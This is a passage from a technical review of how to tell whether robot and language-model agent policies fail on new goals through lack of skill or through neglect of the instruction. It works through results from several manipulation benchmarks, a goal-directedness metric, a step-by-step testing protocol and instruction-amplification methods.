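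A goal can be at a new distance from the agent even when its location is familiar. For example, an agent may have trained on reaching a certain corner from 5 metres away and then have to reach it from 40 metres. Myers and colleagues study this case, in which the training data covers every location but only short trips between them.

Myers and colleagues prove that optimal performance on short trips extends to long ones for policies that are "planning invariant". Such a policy takes the same action whether its goal is the distant destination g or a waypoint w on the best route there, so π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w). If the policy can handle trips of length c, it can handle trips of length 2c by acting as if the goal were the midpoint, and repeating the argument covers 4c, 8c and so on. Policies without this property have no such guarantee, and Myers and colleagues construct some that are optimal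 up to a certain distance and suboptimal one step beyond it.

In practice, policies lose some success each time the distance to the goal doubles. The fraction that remains is called η. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.5 for several policies and about 0.8 for a method designed around the triangle inequality. If η stayed constant, two doublings would leave 25% of the original success at η = 0.5 and 64% at η = 0.8. Simulated four-legged and humanoid robots were also trained on goals within 10 metres and tested on goals up to 50 metres away. The design of the network again affected how much success remained, and no method generalized perfectly.

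Part of such a loss may be physical. A robot that completes each 10-metre stretch with probability 0.9 completes 40 metres with probability 0.66, even if it interprets the goal perfectly. Myers and colleagues checked for this in the navigation task by giving policies a series of waypoints towards the same distant goals, so the route was equally long but each target was near. The more policies relied on the waypoints, the more their success rates also tended to fall when the distance doubled. The main obstacle for the policies that relied more on waypoints was interpretation, because they could complete each part of the trip but could not work out from a distant goal which way to set off.

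The more likely obstacle depends on the task. A long walk uses the same steps as a short one, so the difficulty is in choosing the direction. In sliding, a longer distance needs a different movement. A request for a higher return than any in the data could fail for either reason.

### A new combination of subgoals

*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a policy can fail to understand a goal even when the movements needed to reach it are available. It uses OGBench mazes in which every recorded route is at most four cells long, and tests the policy on longer routes that join several of them. The training data includes each location as a goal but contains no trips this long.

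The baseline was behaviour cloning with goals taken from later in the same recorded route. The modified version took half of its training goals from a model trained to predict where an agent might end up if it could switch from one recorded route to another. The recorded actions stayed the same.

| Training goals | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze | Average, including a maze with teleports |
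|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same route | 55% | 26% | 0% | 31% |
| Half predicted across routes | 99% | 97% | 54% | 79% |

A policy that had never crossed the giant maze crossed it about half the time after training on new goals for the recorded actions, so the recordings already contained the necessary movements. The original policy had not learned to connect a distant goal with the first step towards it. Predictions that stayed within single routes raised the average only to 37%, so extra training goals in general don't explain the gain.

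The result carried over to harder settings. In mazes that a simulated four-legged robot sees through a camera, success rose from 29% to 56%. It rose from 13% to 52% in manipulation tasks that require several actions, when each training recording shows only one, such as a button press. The baseline scored 44% on the same manipulation tasks when its recordings were longer and combined several actions. Execution probably matters more in manipulation than in the mazes, because when a robot stacks three cubes, any error in placing the first affects the rest of the stack.

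### A new object

When the goal is an unseen object, the robot can fail to match an unfamiliar word to the right thing on the table, and it can also fail to grip a shape it has never handled. Pretraining on web images may help it match the word to the object, but not grip the object.

Fang and colleagues included 15 tasks in LIBERO-CF whose target objects were absent from the fine-tuning data. They ran the policies normally and with a method that amplifies the instruction's effect on the robot's actions. Each table cell shows the percentage of runs in which the gripper touched the target object, then the percentage in which the robot completed the task.

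| Policy | New goal | Original goal | New goal, amplified | Original goal, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.0 / 0.1 | 87.3 / 81.7 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 50.1 / 22.7 |
| π0 | 18.0 / 2.7 | 72.4 / 52.9 | 27.6 / 2.1 | 47.5 / 19.2 |
| π0.5 | 20.7 / 6.9 | 74.0 / 69.6 | 36.4 / 10.3 | 52.8 / 37.1 |

In the first two columns, all three policies appear to have ignored the new goal and mostly carried on with the original task. The unfamiliar objects can't explain all of this, since π0.5 did no better on CF-Object, where the objects are known.

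The amplified runs complicate that reading. OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task in 22.7% of runs instead of 81.7%, but it touched the new object barely more often and almost never finished the new task. Weakening its habit of doing the original task did not reveal an ability to follow the new instruction. For π0.5, contact with the new object rose by about 16 percentage points and completion by only 3, so some of its earlier failures to approach the object came from the same habit, and much of the rest came from lack of skill. Strong amplification also makes movements less accurate, which may have prevented some completions.

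A small test on a real robot arm gives stronger evidence that failures on new goals come from repeating the old task. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with a cup as the usual target, then asked it for a cube and a basketball, neither of which was in the fine-tuning data. It succeeded in 50% of runs with the cube and 60% with the basketball, and in four of the five cube failures it followed the old task. The policy can evidently recognise and grip the cube, because it did so in half the runs, and general inability therefore does not explain those four failures. However, four runs is a small sample, and the large pretraining dataset may have made the cube familiar.

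### A new relation or count

A robot can learn every word and movement an instruction requires and still fail when the instruction involves a relation or a count. In *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) tested this on a real robot arm with six kinds of task, withholding certain pairings from training. For example, the robot learned to pick out an upside-down striped cup and to move a white cup, but no training instruction asked for the upside-down white cup. Swaps to the withheld pairings are recombined swaps, as defined earlier, so they show how performance changes when only the combination is new.

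The three policies that completed the full test were π0.5, MolmoAct2 and a version of GR00T N1.7 with a frozen language model. Their success rates fell from 67.5–73.3% on familiar pairings to 40.7–52.0% on withheld ones. Counting was the extreme case, with instructions to leave an exact number of objects in a bowl. Training included goals of zero, one, two and three objects, and both adding and removing objects, but not going from two objects to one or from two to three.

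| Policy | Familiar counting | Withheld counting | Direct request in withheld scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 50 | 11 of 20 |
| MolmoAct2 | 12 of 20 | 0 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 12 of 20 | 0 of 50 | 12 of 20 |

The robot did not move in 148 of the 150 failures. It was capable of the movement, because the same policies succeeded in 55% to 80% of runs in the same kinds of scene when the instruction named the object to move. This also rules out goal-blindness, since changing only the instruction got the robot moving. Failure to interpret the instruction is a much more likely explanation.

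The choice of withheld cases suggests why the policy stayed still. If every counting demonstration moved one object, then none began with two objects in the bowl, but several ended with two. A policy could have learned from this that a counting task is finished when the bowl holds two objects. Tien-Smith and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits a policy that has linked a scene with stopping and hasn't learned a general concept of number.

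New pairings did much less harm in other tasks. The directional training instructions never paired a green pen with a red block, but π0.5 placed the pen on the requested side of the block in 72% of runs, compared with 65% for familiar pairs. GR00T N1.7 also did slightly better on the withheld pairs, while MolmoAct2's success rate fell from 80% on familiar pairs to 50% on withheld ones.

In the task with the upside-down cup, the robot had to choose between two objects of the same kind, so guessing would have been right about half the time. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 together succeeded in only 35 of 100 runs, and almost all the failures were choices of the wrong object. Both policies seem to have been biased toward the object whose state matched the training instructions for that kind of object. Yet on familiar pairings they succeeded in 80% and 85% of runs, so they could use words such as "upside-down"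 in those cases.

*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated training scenes that each allow several tasks, so a policy can't do well in training without the instruction. The scene leaves an average of 3.8 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.9 bits across the four LIBERO suites. *RoboFollow* separately scores "intent", which is whether the robot attempts the right object, relation or route at each stage, and "execution", which is whether it completes that stage. The table shows the scores for π0.5, averaged over four families of scene.

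| Level | What differs from training | Intent | Execution | Intent with an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | 92.1% | 90.4% | 14.9% |
| L1 | Positions of the objects | 56.0% | 52.8% | 8.0% |
| L2 | Instruction recombines known terms | 38.5% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| L3 | Both | 36.1% | 33.4% | 12.0% |

L2 is the level closest to a goal swap, because the layout stays the same. The execution score is only slightly below the intent score, so when π0.5 attempted the right thing, it usually succeeded. This result is more likely because the benchmark only requires movements that occur in training. The remaining obstacle is interpretation, and a further check by Guo and colleagues supports this. The fine-tuned vision-language model inside π0.5 correctly answered three of their 20 questions about the objects, colours and positions in one family of scenes.

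At L2, the intent score with an instruction was still well above the 14.3% without one, so the new instruction had some effect. But partial credit makes that effect look larger than it is. In the scenes where the instruction specifies a route, seven of the nine policies had L2 intent scores between 29.7% and 33.2% but completed at most 2% of the tasks. These similar scores suggest that the policies earned credit for the same early stages and missed the new part.

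More data of the same kind helped little. In one family of scenes, doubling the number of demonstrations for each task raised π0.5's intent score from 88.4% to 93.6% on familiar instructions and from 33.5% to 37.8% on new combinations. The gap stayed at about 55 points, as one would expect if extra demonstrations of old goals do little to prepare a policy for new ones.

### What the drop measures

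The drop from familiar to novel goals measures how well a policy generalizes, not how much it uses its goal input. In Yang and colleagues' reaching task, behaviour cloning reached 92.0% of familiar positions and 30.4% of novel ones. An agent that ignored its goal could not have reached 92% of a set of different positions, so ignoring the goal does not explain the failures on the novel positions, which were on the left side of the table. The same is true of π0.5 in *RoboFollow*, where removing the instruction cut its intent score on familiar tasks from 92.1% to 14.9%.

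A policy might use familiar goals but neglect unfamiliar ones, like the invented policy that moves the bowl whenever it doesn't recognise a request. In a swap test, such a policy behaves exactly like one that tries to interpret the request and fails, so repeating the test won't distinguish them.

Showing that a policy neglected the new goal therefore requires evidence from outside the failed runs. The most direct evidence is a positive control showing that the policy can interpret the new goal and achieve it. The cube test comes close, because the same policy succeeded half the time with the same request. Learning speed is weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues took agents trained only on the right side of the table and trained them further on both sides, and most learned faster than an agent trained from scratch. By the provisional criterion of Shah and colleagues, this suggests some hidden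 capability, although the further training also included familiar goals.

### Why the cause may not matter for safety

Whether a robot ignored an instruction or failed to understand it may not matter to the person who has to redirect it. Suppose a robot is carrying a hot pan to the table, and a person tells it to put the pan in the sink. If it continues to the table, the person is in the same danger either way. Fang and colleagues warn that policies that can't follow the user even in familiar surroundings pose significant safety risks. This concern is greatest for novel goals, because people often need to redirect a robot in situations that nobody thought to demonstrate.

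On this view, a confused robot should stop or ask, and a tester should count competent pursuit of the old goal as a failure without first diagnosing the cause. That seems like the right standard for deployment. The results with unseen objects are bad by that standard, since π0.5 completed the original task in 69.6% of those runs.

The robots' stillness in the counting task was not caution, because whether a robot stopped depended far more on the kind of task than on whether stopping was right. Tien-Smith and colleagues also gave the robots requests that no object in the scene could satisfy, such as a request for an object in a state that none of them was in. In the tasks about object states and positions in a row, the right response was to stay still, but all three policies moved in all 20 runs of each task. When the robot had to correct the position of an object that was already near its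 reference object, the policies often stayed still and succeeded in only 5% to 15% of runs.

The cause still matters for predicting the next failure. If a policy fails only on novel goals, an operator can use it fairly safely by keeping to requests that testers have tried, but a goal-blind policy can't be redirected even with those requests. A small change of wording can be enough to take a request outside the tested set. When Tien-Smith and colleagues rephrased direct requests to move a named object, π0.5 and MolmoAct2 succeeded as often as before, but GR00T N1.7 fell from 49 successes in 60 runs to 42.

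## Tests that separate inability from neglect

A robot that keeps moving the bowl when asked for the mug may be unable to respond correctly, or it may have the ability but not use it. Testers can distinguish these cases with controls, which are extra measurements or runs that each rule out another explanation for the failure.

### Scoring each stage of a run

The cheapest control, recording which object the robot went for as well as whether it finished the task, needs no extra runs.

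Fang and colleagues kept such records for their real robot arm. In the scene with three identical cups, π0.5 had mostly practised taking the middle one. In another scene, the usual target was the tape. The table shows which object the robot went for in ten runs of each request, with the number of successful pickups in brackets.

| Request | Usual object | Requested object | Third object |
|---|---|---|---|
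| Left cup | 8 (8) | 2 (1) | 0 |
| Right cup | 7 (7) | 3 (3) | 0 |
| Mustard | 3 (3) | 6 (3) | 1 (0) |
| Pringles | 0 | 8 (2) | 2 (1) |

The robot succeeded in one of ten trials with the left cup and two of ten with the Pringles, but the failures had different causes. When asked for the left cup, it took the middle one eight times and never dropped it. The cups are identical, so it could probably have lifted the left one too. When asked for the Pringles, it went for them eight times and failed to pick them up in six. More gripping practice would help with the Pringles but do little for the cups.

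Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) designed an experiment around this kind of scoring in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*. A simulated arm faces an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker pen, and the instruction names one to grasp. The researchers record whether the gripper ends within 5 cm of the named object, whether the robot grasps anything during the run, and whether it is holding the named object at the end.

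In one test, SmolVLA was trained with each object in three of five regions of the table, then tested with each object in its two remaining regions. The policy had seen every object and every region, but not these pairings. The figures are percentages of 100 runs.

| Pairings of object and region | Reaches named object | Grasps anything | Holds named object at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 100 | 57 | 44 |
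| Held out | 2 | 31 | 0 |

A robot that went to one of the five regions at random would have reached the named object in about 20% of runs. SmolVLA reached it in 2%, so it was systematically going elsewhere. We would expect this if it went only to the three regions where it had learned to find that object.

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies keep their manipulation skill but lose the ability to pick the right object. The held-out pairings partly support this, because reaching collapsed while grasping fell by a little under half. But the claim is poorly supported when objects can be anywhere on the table. SmolVLA grasped something in 98% of runs when each object stayed within a small region, but in only 12% under full randomization, so its grasping skill isn't robust.

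The study includes a cleaner test, in which a single object is placed at random on the table, so the robot has no choice to make. SmolVLA reached the object in 38% of runs, grasped it at some point in 24% and was holding it at the end in 15%. Most of the fall in success, from 90% with small regions to 2% with five randomly placed objects, can therefore be explained without a failure of choice. A robot that succeeded 15% of the time with one object and chose among five at random would succeed 3% of the time, close to the measured 2%.

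Adding a second object cut the rate of grasping anything from 24% to 4%. Choosing the wrong object can't explain the drop, because grasping the wrong object still counts. The researchers suggest that many grasps in crowded scenes are accidents, in which the robot reaches smoothly towards an arbitrary spot and sometimes closes on whatever is there. If so, the grasp rate overstates the robot's skill when the table is full, because the robot can still reach smoothly but has not shown that it can grasp an object it sees.

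This study moved the objects but didn't swap goals. No scene had a usual target, so the results can't show that a policy kept pursuing an original goal.

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind LIBERO-CF) found the opposite pattern in 50 simulated tasks. Averaged over the task categories, a fine-tuned π0 approached the right object in 84.5% of runs, grasped it in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. The paper describes this as a gap between good intentions and poor execution. However, many of the scenes contained only the object to move and the place to put it, so the robot had few wrong objects to approach. In the hardest category, where a scene might hold an orange next to the requested carton of orange juice, π0 approached the right object in only 38.9% of runs. A high approach rate is good evidence that a policy follows instructions only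 if the scene contains another plausible object.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a choice. *ManipScope* compares the first object the robot touches with the first one it moves by at least 5 cm. In 21 successful runs, the robot touched a wrong object first, but in 15 of them that object moved less than 5 cm. Most of those touches were probably accidental, so the distance moved is the better measure.

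With that measure, *ManipScope* distinguishes scenes with similar success rates. Policies succeeded in under 10% of runs both when asked for the block on a plate and when asked for the block behind a can. In the first scene, they moved only a wrong object in 71.8% of the failed runs. In the second, they moved nothing in 60.1% of the failed runs, which could mean that the can was in the way.

Human observers can also sort failures, provided they exclude changes for which the old behaviour is still correct. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, annotators judged that π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of 381 recordings and the changed request, at least roughly, in 27%. In 90 of those recordings, the familiar behaviour could still have been right. Excluding these 90 raises the share of familiar behaviour to 87%.

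One policy can also fail in different ways on different tasks, so a tester can't assume that a diagnosis from one task carries over to another. *APT* reports 20 trials in which its policy had to carry out several tasks in sequence. The policy succeeded fully in 13, misread the language in six and failed physically in one. But when it had to pick objects out of clutter, its remaining failures came mostly at the contact and placement stages.

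### Removing the original object

Stage scoring shows that a robot went for the wrong object, but not whether it could have handled the right one. One way to find out is to remove the original object and keep the new instructions the same, as Fang and colleagues did with the CF-Spatial tasks in LIBERO-CF. Each cell shows the percentage of runs, first with the original object present and then with it removed.

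| Policy | Touches new target | Completes new task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 / 31.9 | 1.1 / 14.4 |
| π0 | 70.9 / 92.7 | 34.4 / 51.1 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 / 68.5 | 24.4 / 54.4 |
| Average | 39.0 / 64.4 | 20.0 / 40.0 |

The policies had no further training between the two conditions, so they already had whatever skill produced the extra successes. The completion rate for π0.5 more than doubled, so inability to make the movement can't fully explain its failures in the full scene.

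Removing the old object makes the task easier even for a policy that ignores its instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that π0.5 understood the request all along and was drawn away by the old object. Suppose a goal-blind robot takes the bowl whenever there is one and the ramekin otherwise. With the bowl gone, it will pass every test that asks for the ramekin. Removing the bowl also leaves less clutter to knock into and makes the image look less like the one that training paired with the old task.

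The reduced scene may have helped π0.5 with more than choosing the object. If every completed run included contact with the target, then among the runs in which π0.5 touched the target, it completed 62% in the full scene and 79% in the reduced one. Either the movement became easier, or the robot less often left the target halfway to return to its usual task.

The tester could check whether π0.5 was responding to the instruction by repeating the reduced scene with an empty instruction, and again with a request for another of the remaining objects. If π0.5 still moved the ramekin in about half of those runs, the rise to 54.4% would not be evidence that it used language. If it moved the ramekin only when asked, that would show it can interpret the request and carry it out. A third set of runs, with an irrelevant object removed and the original object left in place, would measure the effect of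 clutter.

### Showing that the goal was achievable

A failed swap means little if the task was impossible or if the scoring software can't recognise success. The instruction bug in the LIBERO-PRO code would have made even a perfect policy fail. Testers can guard against such problems with a positive control, which means running a system that should pass and checking that it does.

*ManipScope*, which runs every available instruction from the same starting state, has the most complete set of such controls. Its ten simulated scenes have two to four candidate objects each, with requests such as "the red block", "the larger block" or "the cup on the tray". It puts each starting state into one of four categories, according to the first object that the robot moves:

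- **Follow**: the robot moves the requested object first under every instruction.
- **Fixed**: it moves the same object first whatever the instruction.
- **No movement**: it never moves anything.
- **Mixed**: any other pattern.

The researchers tested twelve policies but excluded two from the pooled results, one because it takes task names instead of instructions and the other because it fails nearly all of its own training tasks. As a baseline, they calculated the expected score for ignoring the instruction and picking an object at random. Their positive control was an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6, which looks at images of the scene and moves the robot by calling software tools.

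| System | Follow | Fixed | No movement | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten policies, 1,000 states | 3.9% | 68% | 5% | 23% |
| Random chooser | 16% | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-6 agent, 50 states | 88% | 2% | 0% | 10% |

With k candidates, the chooser has a 1/k chance of picking the requested object under each of k instructions, so it follows all of them with probability (1/k)^k. That is 25% for two candidates, 3.7% for three and 0.4% for four. It picks the same object every time with probability (1/k)^(k−1).

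If runs are independent, no goal-blind policy can have a higher expected score than the chooser. Suppose a policy moves candidate i first with probability q_i, whatever the instruction. It follows every instruction with probability q₁q₂…q_k. Because the q_i sum to at most 1, this product is largest when each equals 1/k, as it does for the chooser. This limit is the joint version of the 1/k bound on average success. A score reliably above the chooser's therefore shows that the policy uses its instruction.

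The ten policies scored well below the chooser because most of them had a fixed preference. When asked for the smaller of two blocks, they moved it first in 89 of 100 runs, but when asked for the larger one, they moved that one first in only 8. An ordinary success rate can therefore mean little. Across all twelve policies, it was 77.0% in the scene that always asks for the smaller block and 1.2% in the scene that always asks for the block on the plate.

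Pooling the results hides exceptions. LingBot-VA has a perfect score with the three coloured blocks, but overall it follows every instruction on 17% of its states, which looks like guessing.

The GPT-6 agent scored 88%, which shows that the requests are clear, the robot can reach the objects and the scoring works. The researchers needed further controls to test whether the policies could have done as well, because the agent controls the robot through a different interface and gets feedback from its tools.

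To rule out the possibility that the new scenes had confused the policies, the researchers gave new requests in three unmodified training tasks, two with coloured blocks and one with blocks of different sizes. On the colour tasks, they considered only the six policies whose ordinary success rates matched the published ones. When asked for the blue block, five of the six moved the red block first in 99 of 100 combined runs and never moved the blue one first. The sixth, π0.5, moved the blue block first in 15 of 20 runs. On the size task, eight policies asked for the largest block moved it first in 1 of 160 combined runs.

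The preferred block in each task was the one that the training demonstrations handle first. The researchers recorded this prediction for the size task before collecting any results. They point out that the smallest block may also be the easiest to grasp.

The policies might also have failed because they lacked the necessary skills. To check, the researchers ran all ten policies on the training tasks from which they had built the scenes, using the original instructions. Nine policies each completed at least nine of the ten tasks in 70% or more of runs. When the researchers excluded every combination of policy and scene with a clear gap in skill, policies still followed every instruction on only 3.1% of states.

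Two of the policies also show that a policy can be better at the training tasks than at following instructions, or the reverse. WLA succeeded in at least 70% of runs on every one of those training tasks, but there was no state among its 100 on which it followed every instruction. π0.5 was the weakest of the ten at the training tasks and often failed to stack or sort the blocks, but it was one of the two best at choosing a block by colour.

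*ManipScope* also includes an alternative to removing the original object. In three scenes, the GPT-6 agent read the instruction and moved the open gripper to the requested object without grasping it. The policy DM0.5 then took over with the same instruction. Each scene had ten states, and DM0.5 alone had not followed every instruction in any of them. With this help, it followed every instruction in seven, six and three of the ten states, respectively. All the objects stayed on the table, so the scene was no simpler. But the arm started next to the requested object, which would also help a policy that grasps whatever is nearest. The test therefore shows that DM0.5 could often handle the requested object, but not that it could identify it from the instruction.

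*ManipScope* acknowledges that none of these controls can distinguish a policy that ignores the word "blue" from one that never learned what it means. No instruction in the block tasks used for training had to single out one block, so the policies didn't need to learn the word's meaning. LingBot-VA and π0.5 were reportedly trained on the same demonstrations and did learn to follow colours, so the data made this failure likely but not inevitable.

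A policy that passes a swap also needs a control, because it may simply be going to the place where the named object stood in training. A tester can detect this only by asking for an object that is no longer in that place. *ManipScope* also tested the LIBERO version of π0.5 on LIBERO-Object, where the training targets only ever stand in two places. When asked for the object in the other target place, π0.5 moved it first in 99 of 100 runs, which on its own would suggest that it recognises objects by name. When asked for objects standing anywhere else, it moved the right one first in 49 of 400 runs. In 295 of those 400, it went to the place where the named object had stood in its own training scene, a habit that Zhang and colleagues also found.

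### Measuring ability separately

These controls give a yes or no for each explanation. A number would be more useful for comparing policies, and a raw success rate won't do, because it combines ability with the use of that ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how far an agent uses the abilities it has to pursue the goal it was given:

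GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π_c] − E[R_π₀])

E[R_π] is the agent's average score on the task, and E[R_π₀] is the average score from acting at random. The maximum is over all policies with the same relevant abilities, c, so it is the best score the agent could get by using those abilities fully. A result of 1 means the agent uses its abilities fully, even if those abilities are weak, and 0 means it does no better than random. A result above 1 means the tester underestimated what the agent can do.

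The hard part is estimating the maximum. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting a task into parts in Blocksworld, a simulated world of blocks. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one reading is typically off by 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 readings is typically off by 0.2 cm, so a model with the goal of building the tallest tower should measure repeatedly.

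The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of that size, picks the two blocks that seem tallest and stacks them. The average height of its towers estimates what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it can. The researchers get the score by comparing this average with the height of the towers the model actually builds.

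The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, all long since superseded. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The researchers found that the larger task's longer text did not explain the drop. Encouraging a model in its prompt helped somewhat, but the model still performed well below its estimated best.

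The method assumes that the model knows how to combine the subtasks. If a model can measure and stack blocks but doesn't realise that it should measure first, the formula counts a lack of planning ability as a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, but in three of the four tasks they first had to prompt the models to consider more than one arrangement of blocks.

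The LIBERO-CF results can illustrate how the formula would apply to a goal swap. This calculation is not from either paper. Take π0.5's 24.4% completion rate in the full scene as its performance, and its 54.4% with the original object removed as an estimate of its ability. Random arm movements would almost never complete the task, so set the baseline to zero:

GD ≈ (24.4 − 0) / (54.4 − 0) ≈ 0.45

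By this estimate, π0.5 achieves a little under half of what it could on the new tasks. The same calculation gives a fraction of 0.67 for π0 and 0.08 for OpenVLA-OFT, which also has the least ability at these tasks.

The score of 0.45 depends heavily on whether 54.4% is a fair estimate of π0.5's ability. The reduced scene is easier, so its ability in the full scene may be lower. If it were 40%, the score would be 0.61. But π0.5 may have neglected some instructions in the reduced scene too, in which case its ability is higher than 54.4% and the score should be lower. The calculation is best used to compare policies tested in the same two conditions.

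The random baseline can also give a high score to a policy that ignores its goal. A policy that always picks the smaller block would score well when instructed to pick the smaller block, because random movements rarely pick up anything. For a goal swap, a better baseline is how often the policy achieves the new goal when given the original instruction. The score then counts only successes that depend on the goal input.

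*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also treats capability as a confounder, a factor that affects the result and could be mistaken for the thing under study. The paper tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, as it moves one square at a time through a grid towards a goal. All its moves were optimal in grids without internal walls, compared with 66.6% in the most maze-like grids. The kind of goal was the same throughout, so the drop does not show that the model pursued the goal less strongly.

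To keep difficulty constant, the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or exchanged the start and the goal, all of which leave the shortest route the same length. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the agent's performance. Exchanging the start and the goal also moves the agent, so it isn't a pure goal swap, but a pure swap can control for difficulty in the same way. If the new goal is as hard to reach as the original, a drop in performance after the swap can't be due to difficulty.

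The study also found that an agent can be distracted from a goal it is well able to reach. The researchers put a key in a grid with no door, so the key was useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Inability is a poor explanation for these detours. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in its prompt doesn't always override this association.

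Other errors looked more like mistakes about the grid. The researchers trained a small network to read the agent's internal activations and reconstruct the grid as the agent represents it. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one. An agent making such a move may be pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate representation of the grid, which is a failure of ability. However, the reconstruction gets only about 70% of squares right, and several moves can be optimal at once, so some of these matches must be due to chance.

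### A minimal protocol

The order of the controls matters because each one makes sense only if the earlier ones succeeded. A tester could proceed as follows for the kitchen table with the bowl and mug.

1. **Check the test.** Have a scripted controller or a capable agent attempt every goal in the exact scene, with the same scoring, and log the instruction that reaches the policy. If the controller can't move the mug, choose another goal.
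2. **Check the skill.** Ask the policy for the mug in a scene where training made the mug the goal. If it reaches for the mug and drops it, it lacks the skill, and a failed swap in the kitchen will reveal little about whether it uses its instructions.
3. **Run the swap.** From at least ten starting states, give the policy every available goal, an empty instruction and a repeat of the original goal. Record the first object that it moves and whether it completes the task. If it goes for the mug and fails, the problem is execution in this scene. If it moves the bowl every time, it is persisting, and the next two steps look for the reason. If it follows every goal, go to step 6.
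4. **Try a familiar swap.** Use a scene where training included both goals. If the policy persists there too, it is probably goal-blind in general. If it obeys, it can read and understand "mug", and the failure is specific to scenes like the kitchen.
5. **Remove the bowl.** Run the kitchen scene without it, once with the request for the mug, once with an empty instruction and once with a request for some other object. If the robot moves the mug only when asked, it had the ability and neglected to use it. If it moves the mug whatever the instruction, it has shown skill but no understanding. If it still doesn't move the mug, inability remains the likelier explanation, and brief retraining on the new goal would be the next test.
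6. **Move the objects.** Keep the instruction and put the mug somewhere new. If the robot reaches for the mug's old place, it passed step 3 by remembering a location.

Step 3 is a stronger test with more goals. With two goals, a policy that ignores the goal and picks at random follows both from about a quarter of the starting states. It would pass six or more of ten states only about 2% of the time, so the policy being tested has to pass at least six before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With three goals, passing three of ten is enough, since a random policy would do that well only about 0.5% of the time.

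## Strengthening the goal signal

If a robot keeps going for the bowl after the instruction changes to the mug, a tester can also change the policy and repeat the swap. If the robot moves the mug after a change that only gives the instruction more weight and teaches it nothing, the instruction must already have had some effect on its actions, and it must already have had some of the skill. If only new demonstrations help, the earlier policy may have lacked either the skill or any response to the instruction.

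### Amplifying the instruction

The simplest such change is counterfactual action guidance, from Fang and colleagues. At each step the program computes one action without the instruction and one with it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary policy, and setting it to 0 removes the instruction. Values above 1 amplify the instruction's effect.

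The idea follows from the Bayesian formula P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o), whose second factor is how well an action fits the instruction. To make the instruction count for more, we can raise that factor to the power ω. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to P(a | o, l) / P(a | o), so the new distribution is

P_ω(a) ∝ P(a | o) · [P(a | o, l) / P(a | o)]^ω.

*ACG* (2025) gives an equivalent formula for robot policies under the name classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, P_ω is also normal, with centre (1 − ω)a_without + ω·a_with, which is the formula above rearranged. Real policies don't satisfy that assumption exactly. Fang and colleagues apply the formula directly to the predicted movements and call it a heuristic.

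In an invented one-dimensional example, the bowl is to the robot's left, the mug is to its right, and the instruction asks for the mug. The numbers are the robot's next movement in centimetres, with negative numbers to the left.

| Policy | Without instruction | With "mug" | ω = 1.5 | ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal signal | −4 | −1 | +0.5 | +5 |
| Very weak goal signal | −4 | −3.8 | −3.7 | −3.4 |
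| Goal-blind | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Already obedient | −4 | +2 | +5 | +14 |

The first policy persists with the bowl under ordinary decoding, but a little amplification turns it towards the mug. The second would need ω above 20 to switch. The difference is zero for the goal-blind policy, so changing ω has no effect. Strong guidance makes movements less accurate because a policy that already moves the right distance overshoots, as the last row shows.

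If amplification alone produces new successes, the policy had some skill it wasn't using, and its goal signal was too weak to direct its actions. But a_with − a_without compares the new instruction with no instruction, so part of the difference may come from the presence of any sentence, regardless of its meaning, and amplification strengthens that part too.

### What amplification recovers

Fang and colleagues ran two versions on LIBERO-CF. The training-free version gets a_without from the same policy by dropping the instruction. The other gets it from a separate vision-only model trained on the same demonstrations without the language. They used ω = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT and 1.5 for the rest. Each cell gives the average percentage over the four suites for the ordinary policy, the training-free version, and the version with the separate model, in that order.

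| Policy | Touches new target | Completes new task | Completes original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 30.8 / 40.5 / 46.3 | 13.2 / 16.8 / 21.7 | 60.9 / 43.5 / 36.2 |
| π0 | 28.8 / 31.9 / 37.3 | 9.6 / 9.6 / 10.4 | 45.0 / 27.6 / 25.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 / 5.8 / 11.3 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 2.1 | 78.6 / 76.3 / 41.0 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 / 39.7 / 41.0 | 13.8 / 19.5 / 17.1 | 39.3 / 42.6 / 31.1 |

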